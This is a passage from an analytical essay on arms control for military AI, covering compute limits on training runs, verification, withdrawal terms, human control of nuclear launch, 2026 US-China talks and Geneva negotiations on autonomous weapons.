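Monitoring should be designed for the value that the technology might regain, even if its present value is low. The Biological Weapons Convention had no inspectors to help detect Soviet cheating, partly because American officials thought the weapons hardly mattered. Monitoring for AI would also have to be frequent, because an annual inspection could easily miss a forbidden training run that takes a few weeks. But governments will be least willing to pay for good monitoring during a plateau, when it would seem unnecessary.

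The parties should also decide in advance how to revise the limit. A ceiling written as a fixed amount of computing would weaken each year as algorithms improved, even if no one broke it. If every change required consensus, a country that had discovered a better algorithm could block a reduction. The ceiling could instead fall on a schedule unless both sides agreed to hold it steady. This might tighten the limit too much if algorithms stopped improving, but both sides would then have a reason to relax it.

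Countries are likely to leave an agreement if leaving is easy and the technology becomes valuable again. Finland has to wait until 2027 for its first new mines, but a country could switch chips from running permitted models to training soon after its withdrawal took effect. A six-month notice period would therefore give a rival some warning but no further delay. To slow training after a withdrawal, the parties would have to limit the number of chips or keep them where both sides could watch them.

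A compute limit would also have to be fair enough for both main powers to stay in it. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72 percent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, so an agreement between the two could cover most of the hardware. But freezing each country's total would preserve an American lead of about seven to one, and China would have much the same reason to leave as Japan had when it abandoned the naval limits in the 1930s. A common ceiling on each training run would look fairer but would probably restrict American companies more, since they have more computing power to put into a single run.

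A good substitute could make a limit easier to tolerate, as simulation did for nuclear testing. Companies might accept smaller training runs if they could still improve their products with better algorithms or by using more compute when running models. But these substitutes could defeat the purpose of the limit if they produced the same dangerous capabilities. Simulation worked as a substitute because it maintained old warheads without giving designers much confidence in radically new ones. The closest equivalents for AI, such as specialised medical systems or wider access to models that developers have already tested, would preserve civilian benefits without making models more dangerous. Nobody knows how well civilian benefits can be separated from dangerous capabilities in general-purpose models.

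### Better verification or a plateau

Governments that hope for AI limits could wait for AI's military value to plateau or work on verification now. There is some support for working on verification now in Coe and Vaynman's model, in which even very valuable weapons can be limited if a rival can detect cheating quickly while learning little else.

Fujimoto and Benz conclude that arms control is unprepared for military AI. They recall that under the 1987 missile treaty, inspectors had to tell a banned Soviet missile, the SS-20, from a permitted one that looked the same from outside. Experts developed equipment that distinguished the two by the neutrons they gave off. AI researchers have no comparable instrument for detecting whether a model will behave dangerously, and attempts to work out how neural networks function internally have not yet produced evidence that experts would generally accept.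 A compute limit would be easier to verify than a limit on behaviour, because inspectors would have to measure how much computing a developer had used rather than predict what the resulting model might do.

Waiting for a plateau may also make military uses of AI harder to ban. Lamberth and Scharre think it may be easier to ban weapons that armed forces have not yet come to rely on. Sean Watts's historical review, as they summarise it, supports this by finding that weapons states have widely deployed tend to be hard to regulate. A plateau might come only after armies had built AI into most of what they do. They would then have little use for a better model but would depend heavily on the ones they had, so they might accept a ceiling on further training but not a ban on military uses.

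Verification research therefore seems a better investment than waiting for a plateau. Nobody can control when a plateau comes, and governments could be sure of one only some time after it began. The research would help whether or not a plateau came, but it could not entirely remove the need for one, because states are less willing to admit the inspectors an agreement requires when a technology is very valuable. A plateau might be the best opportunity to get inspectors accepted, if the methods were ready.

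### Human control of nuclear weapons

Countries may give up little by limiting particular uses of AI, even while AI in general is becoming more valuable. Keeping humans in charge of nuclear launches is probably the best example. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, argues that the more confident a country is that its nuclear forces would survive a first strike, the less reason it has to take risks with AI. Such a country's leaders can wait while people check a warning, so a faster automatic response adds little.

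Automation could also be dangerous. There is little data on real nuclear attacks, so engineers would have to train an AI warning system on simulated ones. In 1983 a Soviet warning system that did not use machine learning reported an American attack. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on watch, correctly judged the report a false alarm. Horowitz worries that an officer who trusted an AI system too much would be less likely to question it.

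China, France, Britain and the United States have all said they will not let AI take key decisions about nuclear weapons, and Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2024 that humans should control them. Horowitz does not list Russia among them. During the Cold War the Soviet Union developed Perimeter, which, according to most accounts, would pass launch authority to local commanders if it detected a nuclear attack and the General Staff did not respond. Experts disagree about how it worked and whether it was ever fully deployed.

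Perimeter shows that automation might seem worth the risk to leaders who fear that a surprise attack would kill them before they could retaliate, because an automated system can act without them. Better surveillance of missiles and submarines, or better missile defences, could spread that fear and make automated launch more valuable. Lamberth and Scharre note that an opponent probably could not observe what role AI played in a country's nuclear command. A promise of human control therefore needs little monitoring while automation is unattractive, but would be very hard to monitor if automation became more attractive.

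### Talks between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China, the two leading AI powers, have agreed on measures that require them to give up little. After a summit in Washington in September 2026, they announced a channel for handling AI-related incidents and promised faster work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the White House expected a new dialogue on "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred term for AI, to meet by November.

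Presidents Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said afterwards that they had agreed no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This goes well beyond nuclear weapons, but "major" could be read in many ways. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither government has explained how the promise will work.

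Bessent insisted that the promise had nothing to do with competition between the two countries, and he also said that American laboratories had to keep their lead. Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres that Chinese customers can rent. A headline in Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) also suggests that the two leaders remained far apart on broader rules. Their behaviour is consistent with the idea that states limit what they value least. Both governments give up little by keeping humans involved in the decision to start a major operation, but both still want the most powerful models and the chips to train them.

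The talks still have value. Fujimoto and Benz think it may be too early for AI arms control and recommend starting with confidence-building measures, which reduce risk through openness and cooperation instead of limits. Horowitz considers a 2023 declaration on responsible military use of AI, endorsed by sixty countries, one such measure. These measures may prevent an accident from becoming a war, and officials who have worked together on incidents may find later negotiations easier. But they provide no evidence that either government would accept a limit on something it badly wanted.

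### Autonomous weapons

States are less willing to restrict autonomous weapons, which can find and attack targets with little or no human control. On 21 November 2026 in Geneva, members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which also contains the ban on blinding lasers, agreed to further talks aimed at developing rules within two years, according to Geo News' *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026). About 100 countries wanted binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, and the agreement leaves the question open. A diplomat from a country that supports new laws called the result "disappointing but could have been much worse", according to The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026).

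The reluctant countries include those that already have the technology, according to The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026). This fits the claim that high military value makes agreement harder. Countries without such weapons would also naturally favour a ban on everyone else's, so their support is little evidence of whether they would give up something useful. Meanwhile, armies have gained experience with these weapons in Ukraine, Sudan and the Middle East, which may make the weapons harder to restrict.

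Vaynman and Volpe suggest that states should focus on behaviour when they cannot safely verify capabilities. Lamberth proposes an agreement on incidents involving autonomous systems, modelled on the US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972, as do Scharre and Horowitz. It could set rules for how an unmanned ship behaves near another country's vessels, whatever software it uses, and other countries could see whether the ship obeyed. Vaynman and Volpe admit that this approach detects a violation only after it has done damage, and a software update could change a ship's behaviour overnight.

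Rules of this kind are likely to work better in peacetime than in war. Navies gain little from dangerous encounters in peacetime, but the rule that submarines should warn merchant ships before attacking collapsed in wartime because obeying it took away the submarine's main advantage. A rule that required a human to approve every attack could collapse for a similar reason if it made a weapon too slow to survive.

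The negotiators in Geneva also have to write rules for weapons that will change during the talks. If the growth reported by Bogaart and colleagues continues, companies will be adding AI computing capacity about six times as fast at the end of the two years as at the start.
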